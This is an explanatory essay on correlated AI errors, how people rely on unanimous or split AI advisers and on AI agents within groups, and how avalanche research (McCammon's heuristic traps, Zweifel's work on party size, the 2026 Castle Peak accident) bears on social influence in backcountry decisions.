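*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same error in one person working with an AI, who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own although the two overlap. Economists call this correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate, because she counts the shared evidence twice. Trusting the AI too little can partly offset this error. By the same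 logic, a mildly sceptical party might do better than a trusting one, even without realising that its opinions came from the same source.

Asking several AI assistants helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts, while forecasts from three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

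Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent.

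### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* tested how individuals, rather than groups, respond when AI advisers agree or disagree. The 260 participants in the main study were recruited on a Japanese crowdwork site, and each worked alone with one, three or five AI advisers. Each predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

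For each of 50 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the advisers' predictions and reasons one after another, and then answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64 percent of the time.

People did slightly better with three advisers than with one in two of the tasks. In the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with one. In the dating task, the median score was 68 percent with three advisers and 64 percent with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task.

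The number of advisers had little effect on reliance, but their agreement had a large one. These are the results for panels of three, counting only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority of the panel:

| | Switched to right advice, panel unanimous | Switched to right advice, panel split | Switched to wrong advice, panel unanimous | Switched to wrong advice, panel split |
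|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When all three advisers were wrong, most people gave up a right answer to agree with them, but most kept it if one adviser dissented. However, a dissenter also made people less willing to accept good advice. In panels of five, a single dissenter significantly reduced agreement with the majority in the reoffending and dating tasks. In the reoffending task, people whose first answer went against the panel ended up right 67 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37 percent if one adviser dissented.

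Advisers tend to agree on easy cases, where they are usually right, so that fall doesn't mean that dissent harmed people's judgment. In all three tasks, people's answers still improved after they saw a panel split four to one. They didn't improve after a three-to-two split, which also left people less confident in two of the tasks.

It partly makes sense to follow a unanimous panel more readily, because unanimous panels were right more often. The researchers believe that social conformity also played a part, but their evidence for pressure is weak. On average, people rated the pressure they felt from the AI below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and nine such tests would produce at least one significant result by chance 37 percent of the time. In a second study, 88 more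 people got panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a chatty tone, and relied on these panels no more than others had relied on the plain version.

People seem to have treated the panels mostly as a source of information. In a group of friends, the same advice comes with social pressure that the panels lacked. Someone who could dismiss advice from three chatbots might find it harder to do so when three friends are repeating it.

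### Earlier evidence on second opinions and crowds

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested what happens when someone with an AI recommendation gets a second opinion from a person. Each participant decided alone. In the first of three experiments, 428 crowdworkers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some also saw how another worker had judged the review earlier without AI help.

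The second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, so accuracy didn't change significantly. The effect was larger when the other worker disagreed with the AI more often. In a second experiment, with 516 people, attributing the second opinion to a person or to another AI made no difference. Two of the four groups that received second opinions were less accurate than people who had only the AI.

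People were no more likely to follow the AI when another worker agreed with it than when they saw only the AI's advice. In the first experiment, people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice if the other worker agreed with it than if they saw no second opinion. They did follow the AI more when the worker agreed with it than when the worker disagreed, which fits the results for AI panels. In both studies, this difference seems to have arisen mainly because disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI.

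In a third experiment, 336 people could choose whether to get a second opinion. Overall, having the option still led people to follow less of the AI's wrong advice but reject more of its right advice. However, people who asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, followed less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

These participants may not have thought very hard. The median time spent on the first experiment was 176 seconds, for 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. Reading them all in that time would mean reading about 2,000 words a minute, which is faster than people can read, so many participants must have skimmed the reviews or just looked at the advice. Their behavior is a poor guide to how people act when they have studied a problem and formed their own view.

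Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, directly compared an algorithm with a crowd as sources of advice. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and then estimated again. The researchers gave the same advice but described it either as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 other people.

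The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, as a percentage of the gap between the two. In the first experiment, people with "algorithmic" advice moved 11 percentage points further than people with advice from a crowd on easy photographs, and this difference was 4 points larger on hard ones. In the second, the same people received both kinds of advice and preferred the algorithm only for hard photographs. In the third, half the advice was twice the true number. People moved 11 points less towards bad advice from the crowd and more than 14 points less towards bad advice from the algorithm, so they punished the algorithm's mistakes a little more.

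Bogert and colleagues show that an algorithm can be more persuasive than the average of 5,000 strangers' guesses, particularly on hard questions. That average can influence people only by informing them, because the strangers will never know who ignored them. Four friends waiting for an answer would know, which adds pressure to agree. The study therefore compares the algorithm and the crowd only as sources of information, and doesn't show that an algorithm is more persuasive than a group whose members have to face one another.

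### Groups made up of people and AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied real groups, in which people influenced one another and AI agents took part as members. Each group had 24 players, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both players in a pair described the same abstract figure in one sentence, without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, and higher scores earned more money. Players knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents there were.

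The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where 1 would mean that they were identical:

| AI agents among the 24 players | 0 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did on their own, and it settled on human descriptions that used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, agreement was much weaker. With 18, it was strong again, but the group now described triangles and squares, as the agents did. In every group with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' wording than the agents moved towards people's wording.

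The agents had this influence partly because they all ran on the same language model. They described the figure in similar ways from the first round and changed their wording less than people did. A player who met several agents therefore heard much the same description from what looked like separate players, although the 18 agents were closer to a single source.

After the game, people reviewed nine of their exchanges. They guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered their willingness by 0.46 points. Their willingness rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average wording. A description that people believed came from an AI would thus need to be about two standard deviations closer to that average to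 offset the drop.

The resistance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, where people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AIs than from partners they thought were human. Yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were yielding to wording that had become central in the group more than they were being persuaded by it.

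Although 127 people played in total, this evidence is limited because the researchers ran only one group for each number of agents, and one group might settle on a description more easily than another by luck. The group with 18 agents had just six people in it. People also rated their willingness only once, at the end, so the researchers compared different groups and didn't observe any group move from resistance to acceptance.

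The game also rewarded conformity. The figure had no correct description, and a player who kept writing about a rabbit while 18 agents wrote about triangles lost money. The decision on the slope is different because agreeing with the others doesn't make the snow any safer.

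## What avalanche accidents show about social proof

People who followed bad advice in the experiments so far lost very little, but backcountry skiers, who ski outside patrolled resorts, can die from a bad decision. For more than 20 years, researchers have asked whether the presence of other people leads these skiers into danger. Most of this work builds on Ian McCammon's analysis of American avalanche accidents, which many avalanche instructors teach. His records suggest that people behave differently around others, but they support social proof less strongly than skiers who have taken an avalanche course might expect.

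### Why avalanche terrain is a useful test

According to Behavioral Scientist's *Behavioral Science in the Backcountry*, the victim or somebody in the same party triggers the avalanche in about 90 percent of accidents, and there are usually obvious clues beforehand. McCammon and McNeil's *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents* (2024) examined 240 fatal accidents among skiers and snowboarders since 1974. More than half involved parties that had avalanche training, took deliberate precautions or showed some skill at rescue. About 80 percent of those parties' accidents happened on obvious avalanche paths, which skiers can recognise from features such as a steep, open starting zone or stunted trees. Ignorance is a poor explanation for many of these accidents, so it makes sense to look for a social one.

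Skiers also learn little from experience in avalanche terrain. Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, call it a "wicked learning environment" because bad decisions usually end well. If parties kept choosing slopes that slide under one party in 50, 67 percent of them (0.98²⁰) would ski 20 slopes without an avalanche and never learn that they had misjudged every one. *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain* also notes that a day without an avalanche encourages skiers to repeat the choice. People who learn so little from their own results have good reason to watch what others do, but the others have had the same poor feedback.

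Like the five friends, skiers usually make decisions together and share the danger. Only about one in five of the fatal accidents that McCammon and McNeil studied involved people who were alone or had become separated from their party.

### How McCammon measured exposure to danger

McCammon took up the subject after an avalanche killed his friend Steve. Steve and two partners were heading for a pass by a familiar route on a stormy day when avalanche danger was high. They met another party heading for the same pass, and everyone agreed that staying safe depended mainly on careful route-finding. Ten minutes later, Steve's party triggered the avalanche. All three were experienced skiers with avalanche training, and McCammon wanted to know how such people could see a danger and behave as if it weren't there.

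McCammon's proposed answer was the *heuristic trap*, a rule of thumb that usually works but leads people to discount visible danger in a particular setting. In his first paper on the idea, *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002), he reviewed 622 American accidents, scored 598 of them for exposure to hazard, and looked for four traps, including social proof. *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004) extended the records to 715 accidents between 1972 and 2003 and the list to six traps.

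The exposure score in the 2004 article combines seven warning signs:

| Warning sign | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| Obvious or known avalanche path | 82% |
| New snow (more than 15 cm) or wind loading in the last 48 hours | 66% |
| Cliffs, gullies or trees that made the avalanche more harmful | 58% |
| Regional danger rating of considerable or higher | 55% |
| Other avalanches nearby in the last 48 hours | 35% |
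| Rain or above-freezing temperatures | 20% |
| Cracking, collapsing, hollow sounds or poor stability tests | 17% |

These percentages add up to an average of 3.3 signs per accident, and nearly three-quarters of the accidents had at least three. McCammon chose signs that witnesses, rescuers or investigators could also have noticed, so the score wouldn't depend entirely on survivors. The friends' slope would score for wind loading and the crack. But if an avalanche killed Ruth before she mentioned the crack, investigators would probably never hear of it.

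The score includes dangers but not precautions. A party whose members cross a slope one at a time, so that an avalanche can catch only one of them, scores the same as a party that crosses together. An earlier study of 546 accidents, *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, adjusted for precautions by dividing each party's hazard score by one plus its precaution score.

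McCammon then sorted the accidents by cues that might trigger each trap, such as having met other people, and compared the exposure scores of parties with and without each cue. If a cue leads people to discount danger, parties with that cue should have continued despite more warning signs. Because every party had an accident, the comparison could not measure whether a cue made accidents more likely, only whether parties with the cue had ignored more danger.

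### The six FACETS traps

The initials of the six traps spell FACETS, which instructors use as a memory aid:

| Trap | Rule of thumb | Accidents compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Do what worked here before | 211 on familiar terrain, 56 on unfamiliar |
| Acceptance | Do what will impress people you like or respect | 109 parties with women in them, 371 all-male |
| Consistency | Stick to the first decision | 253 parties committed to a goal, 138 not |
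| Expert halo | Trust the person who seems to know | 133 parties with a clear leader, 465 without |
| Tracks (scarcity) | Take the chance before somebody else does | Of parties that had met others, 31 heading for untracked snow and 180 for tracked |
| Social facilitation | Be bolder in company if you trust your skills, and more careful if you don't | 211 parties that had met others, 97 that had met nobody |

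In all six comparisons, parties with the cue had significantly higher exposure scores. Leaders and the expert halo relate to the larger question of who decides in a party, but acceptance, scarcity and social facilitation all concern how other people's company or competition affects a party.

McCammon tested only one form of *acceptance*, men's wish to impress women. Parties that included women had higher exposure scores, and the difference was clearest among parties that knew about avalanches but had no formal training. The women were slightly less likely than the men to be caught. He suggested that the men took more risk to win the women's respect, but the makeup of the parties is weak evidence for that. Men also want the respect of other men, so acceptance can affect all-male parties too. Mixed parties may also have differed in where they went or how well their members knew each other.

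*Scarcity* is the wish to get to something before others do. The "T" in FACETS refers to first tracks, so the temptation is an untracked slope. Parties that had met others ignored more warning signs when heading for untracked slopes than when heading for tracked ones. Among parties that had met nobody, tracks made no measurable difference. McCammon infers that the presence of rivals matters, which is plausible, but new snow could also explain some of the extra exposure. A storm covers old tracks and also adds a warning sign to the score. The official danger rating, another of the seven signs, was significantly higher on average when scarcity cues were present.

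The 2004 article replaced social proof with *social facilitation*. Social proof gives people a reason to think that the slope is safe. With social facilitation, people may not think the slope is any safer, but they perform differently because others are there, as good skiers do under a chairlift. McCammon notes that the others don't have to be skilled or be judging anyone. A party that meets other skiers is exposed to both influences.

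### What changed when parties met other people

The 2002 paper found evidence that social proof contributed significantly to many accidents and that susceptibility to certain traps varied with training and group size. *Heuristic Traps*, PisteHors' summary of the paper, adds that social proof affected even parties with considerable avalanche awareness when they saw similar groups on a slope.

The 2004 article found that parties that had met others exposed themselves to significantly more warning signs overall. When parties were grouped by size, the difference was marginally significant in parties of three and of four, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference up to 10 percent of the time, and not significant in the other groups. Training made a bigger difference than size. After meeting others, parties with formal training exposed themselves to significantly more danger, while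 those without it exposed themselves to slightly less, a marginally significant decrease. The increase was largest in parties with advanced training. When they were on familiar ground and had met other people, they faced an average of three or four more of the seven warning signs than when neither was true.

Untrained people became more careful, even though they know least about snow and have most to gain from copying others. If social proof were the main influence, one might expect the opposite. The pattern fits social facilitation better, because trained skiers trust their own skills and novices don't. Alternatively, a novice party might meet someone who warns it about the conditions, and a trained party might assume that skiers have packed down a busy slope. McCammon accepts that the trained party's assumption has some basis, since heavy use may stabilise a slope. But at least 63 percent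 of the accidents happened in well-travelled areas.

Tracks are a cleaner test of social proof than meeting other people. When a party has met nobody, tracks are evidence that someone else went, but there is nobody to impress or compete with. McCammon found no measurable difference in these cases. He had at most 97 such parties to compare, so he could have missed a moderate effect, but the 2004 records provide little evidence that tracks alone led these victims to ignore danger.

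McCammon also counted the trap cues present in each accident. The rank correlation between the number of cues and the exposure score was 0.29 for parties with no training, 0.34 for those only aware of avalanches, 0.35 for those with basic training and 0.56 for those with advanced training. A correlation of 1 would mean that accidents with more cues always had higher exposure scores. For all 715 accidents, including 231 for which McCammon couldn't establish the party's training, the correlation was 0.42, higher than in three of the four training groups. Brief reports probably omit many cues and warning signs as well as training, which would make the number of cues and the exposure score rise and fall together whatever the victims did. McCammon acknowledges that uneven reporting may have contributed to the correlation, but doubts that it accounts for all of it.

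### How accident records can mislead

Johnson and colleagues, from Montana State University and the Arctic University of Norway, published the fullest critique of this research. They say McCammon clearly stated the limits of his data, and they mostly criticize the instructors and researchers who used FACETS for more than 15 years without much checking.

Their central objection is that nobody knows how often the same cues are present on trips that end safely. McCammon could determine whether 308 of the accident parties had met other people, and 211 of them (69 percent) had. If half of all skiing parties meet others, those that do have accidents at 2.2 times the rate of those that don't. If 80 percent meet others, their accident rate is only 0.54 times that of the rest. The same records are therefore compatible with meeting others doubling the risk or nearly halving it.

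The accident records leave out trips that ended safely, and so omit almost every decision that skiers make. This also makes the warning signs hard to interpret. A known avalanche path above some trees will have three signs whenever it has snowed recently, and many people ski such places and return safely. McCammon and McNeil cite an estimate that winter backcountry use in the United States has grown eightfold since 1995, while deaths have stayed about level. If that is right, deaths per user have fallen by nearly 90 percent.

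McCammon compared exposure scores within the accidents, so he didn't need to know how many safe parties had met other people. But studying only accidents can distort that comparison too. In a hypothetical example, parties make 20,000 trips to quiet slopes and 20,000 to popular ones, half of each on days with two warning signs and half on days with five, and everyone behaves the same way. On the quiet slopes, avalanches catch 20 parties on two-sign days and 40 on five-sign days, so the accident parties faced an average of 4.0 signs. On the popular slopes, regular skiing breaks up weak layers and prevents 15 of the 20 accidents on two-sign days and 10 of the 40 on five-sign days. The 35 parties still caught there faced an average of 4.6 signs. They look more reckless than the parties caught on the quiet slopes, although they made the same choices and the popular slopes were safer. This happens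 because regular skiing prevents a larger share of the accidents on two-sign days in the example, but nobody knows whether real slopes work this way.

Witnesses could have a similar effect. Suppose every accident had four warning signs. If reports include 90 percent of them when other people were nearby and 60 percent when nobody was, parties that met others would average 3.6 recorded signs and the rest 2.4.

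Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators know that the slope was unstable and may see earlier choices as mistakes, although the party had less to go on. Johnson and colleagues also point out that an accident report often can't show whether a party agreed on a slope or one member chose it. A party that met others may have been following a member who had already chosen the slope at breakfast. McCammon analysed three decades of records together, although equipment, forecasts and the number of skiers changed over that time.

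The vague definitions of the traps make all this harder to resolve. Johnson and colleagues ask how many visits make a slope familiar, and whether it must be familiar to everyone in the party or only to one person. They also argue that most of the six traps are biases, habits and group dynamics rather than heuristics. Definitions of social facilitation also differ. Johnson and colleagues include fresh tracks, whereas McCammon looked at whether parties had met other people. *Modelling risk-taking behaviour of avalanche accident victims* (2020) defines the trap as a readiness to ski a slope because other skiers are there, which leaves out the caution that McCammon found among novices. Researchers who use the same term for different things can appear to confirm each other's findings when they haven't.

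*An Ecological Dynamics Approach to Understanding Human-Environment Interactions* criticizes avalanche researchers more broadly for assuming that flawed decisions or social dynamics cause accidents. McCammon himself called his conclusions preliminary and wrote that only controlled experiments could establish causes.

### Asking skiers about imaginary slopes

Researchers can't ethically send people onto dangerous slopes to see what they do, so they have described slopes to participants instead. By varying the description, they can test a cue's effect without relying on who happened to be in an accident or what a witness remembered. Johnson and colleagues discuss two such experiments.

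In the first, Furman and colleagues recruited 266 people from introductory avalanche courses in the United States. Each read six descriptions of a day's skiing and rated how likely they would be to ski a 33-degree slope. The descriptions varied in their danger rating and in the six FACETS cues. The danger rating had the largest effect. Five of the six cues also made people say they were more likely to ski, including having met other parties on the way and planning to ski an untracked slope. The sixth cue, having both men and women in the group, made no difference.

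In the second, Marengo and colleagues recruited 376 people online in northern Italy and gave each of them four descriptions. They varied the forecast, the steepness, the avalanche equipment, people's familiarity with the slope and whether it already had tracks. The forecast again mattered most. People were also more willing to ski a slope if it was familiar or if it already had tracks.

Johnson and colleagues count both experiments as evidence for the scarcity trap, while noting that the two teams defined it differently. But the Americans were drawn to a slope without tracks, as scarcity predicts, while the Italians were drawn to one with tracks, as social proof predicts. Both results may be right, because tracks can reassure skiers about the danger but also spoil the snow they came for. Which effect is stronger could depend on the people and on the rest of the description. The American descriptions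 said whether the skiers had met other parties, while the Italian ones didn't. A course that warns people about only one effect of tracks may leave them vulnerable to the other.

Neither experiment observed a group making a decision. Participants answered alone about slopes they would never ski, and the descriptions had the important details in capitals, so people could easily guess what the researchers were varying. A wish to impress a companion is also hard to create with the words "mixed-gender group", so the American result doesn't rule out that acceptance affects decisions on a real mountain. Johnson and colleagues want researchers to agree on standard questions and to study successful trips as well as failures. GPS tracking, which some researchers already use, could help if they recorded every party's route along with the forecast, the tracks the party saw and the people it met.

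McCammon's defenders still have a reasonable case. Popular slopes and better witnesses might explain why parties that met others had higher exposure scores, but both should have raised the scores of untrained parties too, and untrained parties that met others scored slightly lower. Furman and colleagues also found that meeting others increased people's stated willingness to ski even when the researchers controlled the description. The case is weakened because the result for untrained parties was only marginally significant. Six traps and four levels of training make 24 comparisons, of which two or three would reach that standard by luck. McCammon also assigned training levels partly by how parties had behaved. His "basic" category, for instance, required both a course and deliberate precautions, so the groups differed in more than whether people had taken a course.

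McCammon has since moved away from cataloguing decision errors. In *Beyond decision making*, a presentation to outdoor risk managers, McCammon (2025) described the data on the effectiveness of teaching human factors as inconclusive and suggested that some indirect evidence points to harm. He proposed asking why an action made sense at the time, instead of why people didn't decide better. His examples of emerging danger include a risk that somebody noticed but didn't mention, and the friends face such a risk while Ruth keeps quiet about the crack.

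### From tracks to recommendations

Tracks on a slope and an AI recommendation can both encourage a party to go, but they justify different amounts of confidence. Tracks show that others went, whereas the recommendation is a claim that going is acceptable.

If the slope held, tracks are also evidence that the snow is safe, though fairly weak evidence. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one slides under one party in 50 while a safe one never does. One party's safe descent raises the probability that the slope is safe from 50 to 50.5 percent. Ten parties' safe descents raise it to 55 percent, if each was a separate test of the snow. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time would raise it from 50 to 80 percent by calling the slope safe. The earlier skiers may have had good reasons for going, which would make their choice stronger evidence than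 their survival, but the friends can't learn those reasons from the tracks.

Tracks also don't show how many people decided against the slope. If nine parties turn back and the tenth skis it, the friends will find one set of tracks and no trace of the other nine. An assistant can recommend staying away, and the friends can ask it for reasons or tell it about the crack. Researchers can also measure overreliance on an assistant, because its recommendation can be right or wrong. They can't do this with tracks, which contain no recommendation.

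Digital maps make it easy to mistake a record of where someone went for advice about where to go. In *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors*, Hartmann and Smith (2026) describe skiers in Norway who triggered an avalanche while following a previously recorded GPS track. The skiers assumed it marked a winter route on slopes gentler than 30 degrees, but it had possibly been recorded in summer. Heatmaps, which combine many people's recorded routes, can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. If an assistant recommends a route because it is popular, the friends may treat its recommendation and the tracks on the slope as separate evidence, even though both reflect the same habit of skiing there. Hartmann and Smith also warn that AI chatbots don't take changing conditions into account when they recommend routes, so their advice can be as out of date as old tracks.

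Social facilitation may not carry over to AI advice. McCammon's parties had met other people, and the avalanche research does not show that a chatbot makes skiers bolder the way company might. But an assistant could put skiers in company by sending several parties to the same slope, where they might compete for fresh snow and could bury one another. Hagedorn (2019) estimated that doubling the number of parties in an area makes avalanches involving more than one party four times as likely, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. Ten parties make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

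Poor feedback, however, affects AI advice as much as it affects tracks. A party that follows an assistant's bad advice onto 20 dangerous slopes will probably still get home safely each time and take those 20 days as evidence that the assistant can be trusted.

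## How leaders, party size and digital tools shape decisions in the mountains

Skiers who learn little from their own trips have good reason to follow somebody who seems to know more. That person has an *expert halo* when others trust their judgment of a danger because they seem generally competent. In McCammon's accident records, parties with a clear leader had ignored more warning signs than parties without one, especially if the leader had no formal avalanche training. Interviews with skiers give some idea of how a party picks its expert and why nobody objects, which accident records don't show.

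### How a party comes to rely on one person

*Group dynamics among recreationists traveling in avalanche terrain* (Zweifel, 2015) describes interviews with 98 people in 29 groups who were skiing in the eastern Swiss Alps.

A party first has to decide who its expert is, and it may do so without comparing qualifications. In one family, the daughter had completed two avalanche courses and had the most experience, but when interviewers asked who led, she named her father, who had no formal training. Zweifel found that people often lead because of their age, personality, athletic skill or place in the family. The five friends look to Karin because she took a course some years ago, but without her they might have looked to the best skier.

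The others then stop checking, which is reasonable if the leader is good enough. As before, five friends who are each right 70 percent of the time would be right 84 percent of the time if they voted, so following Karin is better only if she is right more than 84 percent of the time. But once the others stop looking at the snow, they have no judgments of their own to compare with hers. Since bad decisions in avalanche terrain usually end well, a party can overrate its leader for years.

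A party that defers to its leader may also accept the leader's tolerance for risk. In Zweifel's online survey of 570 people, the informal leaders of groups tended to have more experience and training than their companions, and respondents with more experience were more willing to take risks. Karin may judge the snow better than Ruth does and still accept a chance of an avalanche that Ruth wouldn't. The respondents were volunteers and 87 percent were men, so they may not represent skiers in general.

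Finally, people in groups leave doubts unspoken. One skier told Zweifel about refusing to go any further on a guided tour in Norway because it didn't feel right. The rest of the group agreed at once. "We just needed somebody to vocalize it," the skier said. Several people had apparently kept the same doubt to themselves. The guide dug into the snow to show them that the slope was safe, and the skier thought afterwards that the guide had probably been right.

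Leaders don't always make it easy for others to speak up. A mountain guide told Zweifel that people can see open communication as a sign of either confidence or insecurity. Groups with expertise don't always discuss their decisions either. An off-piste skier described a group in which three members taught avalanche safety, yet at the top of a run, whoever was ready first would announce that he was setting off.

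Groups don't clearly decide better without a leader. Eight of the 29 groups had none, and many of these showed little concern about avalanches. In the other groups without a professional guide, leaders mostly consulted their companions, and nobody reported a conflict. However, Zweifel interviewed the members of each group together, so anyone who had kept quiet on the slope had the same reasons to keep quiet in the interview. Guang, Ahonen and colleagues (2024) argue that a competent leader can reduce a group's risk, while an incompetent one increases it if the others follow uncritically. They surveyed skiers about their own groups, so their data measure how people rate their leaders, not how well those leaders decide.

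### Whether larger parties have more accidents

A larger party could have more people checking the snow or more people following the leader. Zweifel compared the sizes of parties in avalanche accidents with the sizes of parties out on the snow, which McCammon's records did not include. The Swiss comparison used 446 accidents over ten years and 12,847 records of ski tourers and snowshoers from registration boards, experts' counts and a website where people post their trips. The Italian comparison, from South Tyrol, used 91 accidents and 1,927 records from a one-week survey at popular starting points.

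| People in the party | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Swiss parties on the snow | 23% | 41% | 16% | 8% | 3% | 9% |
| Share of Swiss accidents | 8% | 35% | 16% | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| Swiss risk compared with a pair | 0.36 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.54 | 2.30 | about 3 |
| Italian risk compared with a pair | 1.53 | 1 | 2.27 | 3.78 | 3.22 | 4.77 |
| Expected if every person adds the same risk | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 or more |

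Zweifel calculated relative risk by dividing each party size's share of accidents by its share of parties, then dividing the result by the same ratio for pairs. He gives 10.60 for Swiss parties of six or more, but his percentages produce (23/9)/(35/41), or about 3.

Parties of four or more had significantly more accidents than pairs in both countries, but this doesn't prove that they made worse decisions. If every skier has the same small chance q of triggering an avalanche, a party of n has a chance of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or about nq. A party of four would then have about twice the risk of a pair just because it has twice as many people. The last row of the table shows this prediction, and the Swiss figures follow it closely. Most of the Italian figures are higher, but with so few accidents their margins of error include the prediction for every size except people travelling alone.

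Zweifel lists five possible reasons why larger parties are at more risk. Two are physical: a heavier load on the snow and a greater chance of hitting a weak spot. The other three are slower decisions, harder communication and a false sense of security. His data can't separate the effects of these five, and the calculation suggests that the physical reasons might be enough to explain the added risk.

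The figures for people travelling alone are particularly uncertain. Solo travellers made up 17 percent of the parties that signed the registration boards but 27 percent of those the experts counted, so the boards may have missed some of them. People who are alone and dig themselves out of a small avalanche may also never report it. Zweifel still supports the usual advice against going alone, because buried victims have a good chance of surviving only if someone digs them out within about 18 minutes.

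### The Castle Peak accident

On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California's Sierra Nevada killed nine members of a guided party of fifteen. AI isn't known to have played a part, but the accident raises questions about leadership, party size and what people can see on a map. SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* quotes the Sierra Avalanche Center's investigation at length.

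Two parties from Blackbird Mountain Guides had been staying at nearby huts since 15 February. They joined up for the journey out, forming a group of eleven clients and four guides, although the centre's description of the two parties accounts for only nine clients. The storm had left 40 inches of settled snow, and another 4 inches fell every hour. Forecasters had rated the danger as high, one step below extreme, and considered large avalanches "very likely", according to ArcaMax.

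The party crossed a pass and then climbed below Perry Peak through the runout zone, the ground that avalanches from the slopes above can reach. One client had trouble with a ski binding, and he and a guide fell behind. The avalanche buried the other thirteen. One man freed himself, and he, the guide and the delayed client dug out three more survivors, two of whom had snow covering their airways. Three guides and six clients died.

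The investigators found that the party had travelled through a runout zone when an avalanche was likely or very likely, and that it hadn't followed the accepted practice of exposing one person at a time. They noted that parties of four or more are more likely to be caught, citing Zweifel and others (2016). Safer routes had been available, according to 2 News' *California Avalanche*. Blackbird replied that the report "does not reflect the full scope of what transpired" (Carrier Management, 2026).

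In August, Blackbird Mountain Guides released a preliminary report it had commissioned from Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional. The company's *Statements and Reports* (2026) quotes his finding that the avalanche caught the party on wooded ground sloping at only 10 or 11 degrees. A GPS track suggested that the party tried two or three times to cross a creek to the far side of the valley, but that open water probably stopped them. Sharaf also described an alternative route. The Inertia reports that the party avoided it because it crossed private land whose owners had pursued trespassers.

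California's workplace safety agency fined Blackbird $151,300, including $81,000 for failing to correct the hazard of travelling in avalanche terrain when the danger was high (Hernandez, *Backcountry Guide Company Fined $150K for Castle Peak Avalanche*, 2026). The agency considered that failure wilful (KUNR, *Cal/OSHA fines Blackbird Mountain Guides more than $150,000 over deadly avalanche*, 2026). Blackbird appealed, arguing that it had met the standards of the guiding profession, and has since stopped operating.

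Some of the criticism would stand even if everyone had got home. The danger rating, the storm and the size of the party could all be known that morning, and travelling below avalanche slopes in those conditions was risky. Waiting had risks too, because another storm was on its way. The huts had internet access, but the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that it was unclear whether the guides had seen the avalanche warning.

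Other criticism relies on what people learned later. The investigators could outline the avalanche path on a map, whereas the guides were in a blizzard among trees, on ground similar to what they had just crossed. Sharaf thought the guides had most likely failed to space people out because they didn't recognise the path. Dale Atkins, an avalanche expert with five decades of experience, suspected the same. He told the newspaper that keeping a party together makes sense on safer ground in poor visibility, since people can get lost. If he and Sharaf are right, the guides failed to realise that the rule about spacing applied, rather than knowingly ignoring it.

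Nobody knows whether the party triggered the avalanche. If it released naturally, it would also have hit a smaller party in the same place at the same moment. Crossing one at a time would still have helped, because the avalanche would have caught one person and left fourteen to dig, instead of catching thirteen and leaving two. Spacing does little to change each person's chance of being hit by a natural avalanche, since someone crossing alone spends about as long below the slope as someone crossing in a line.

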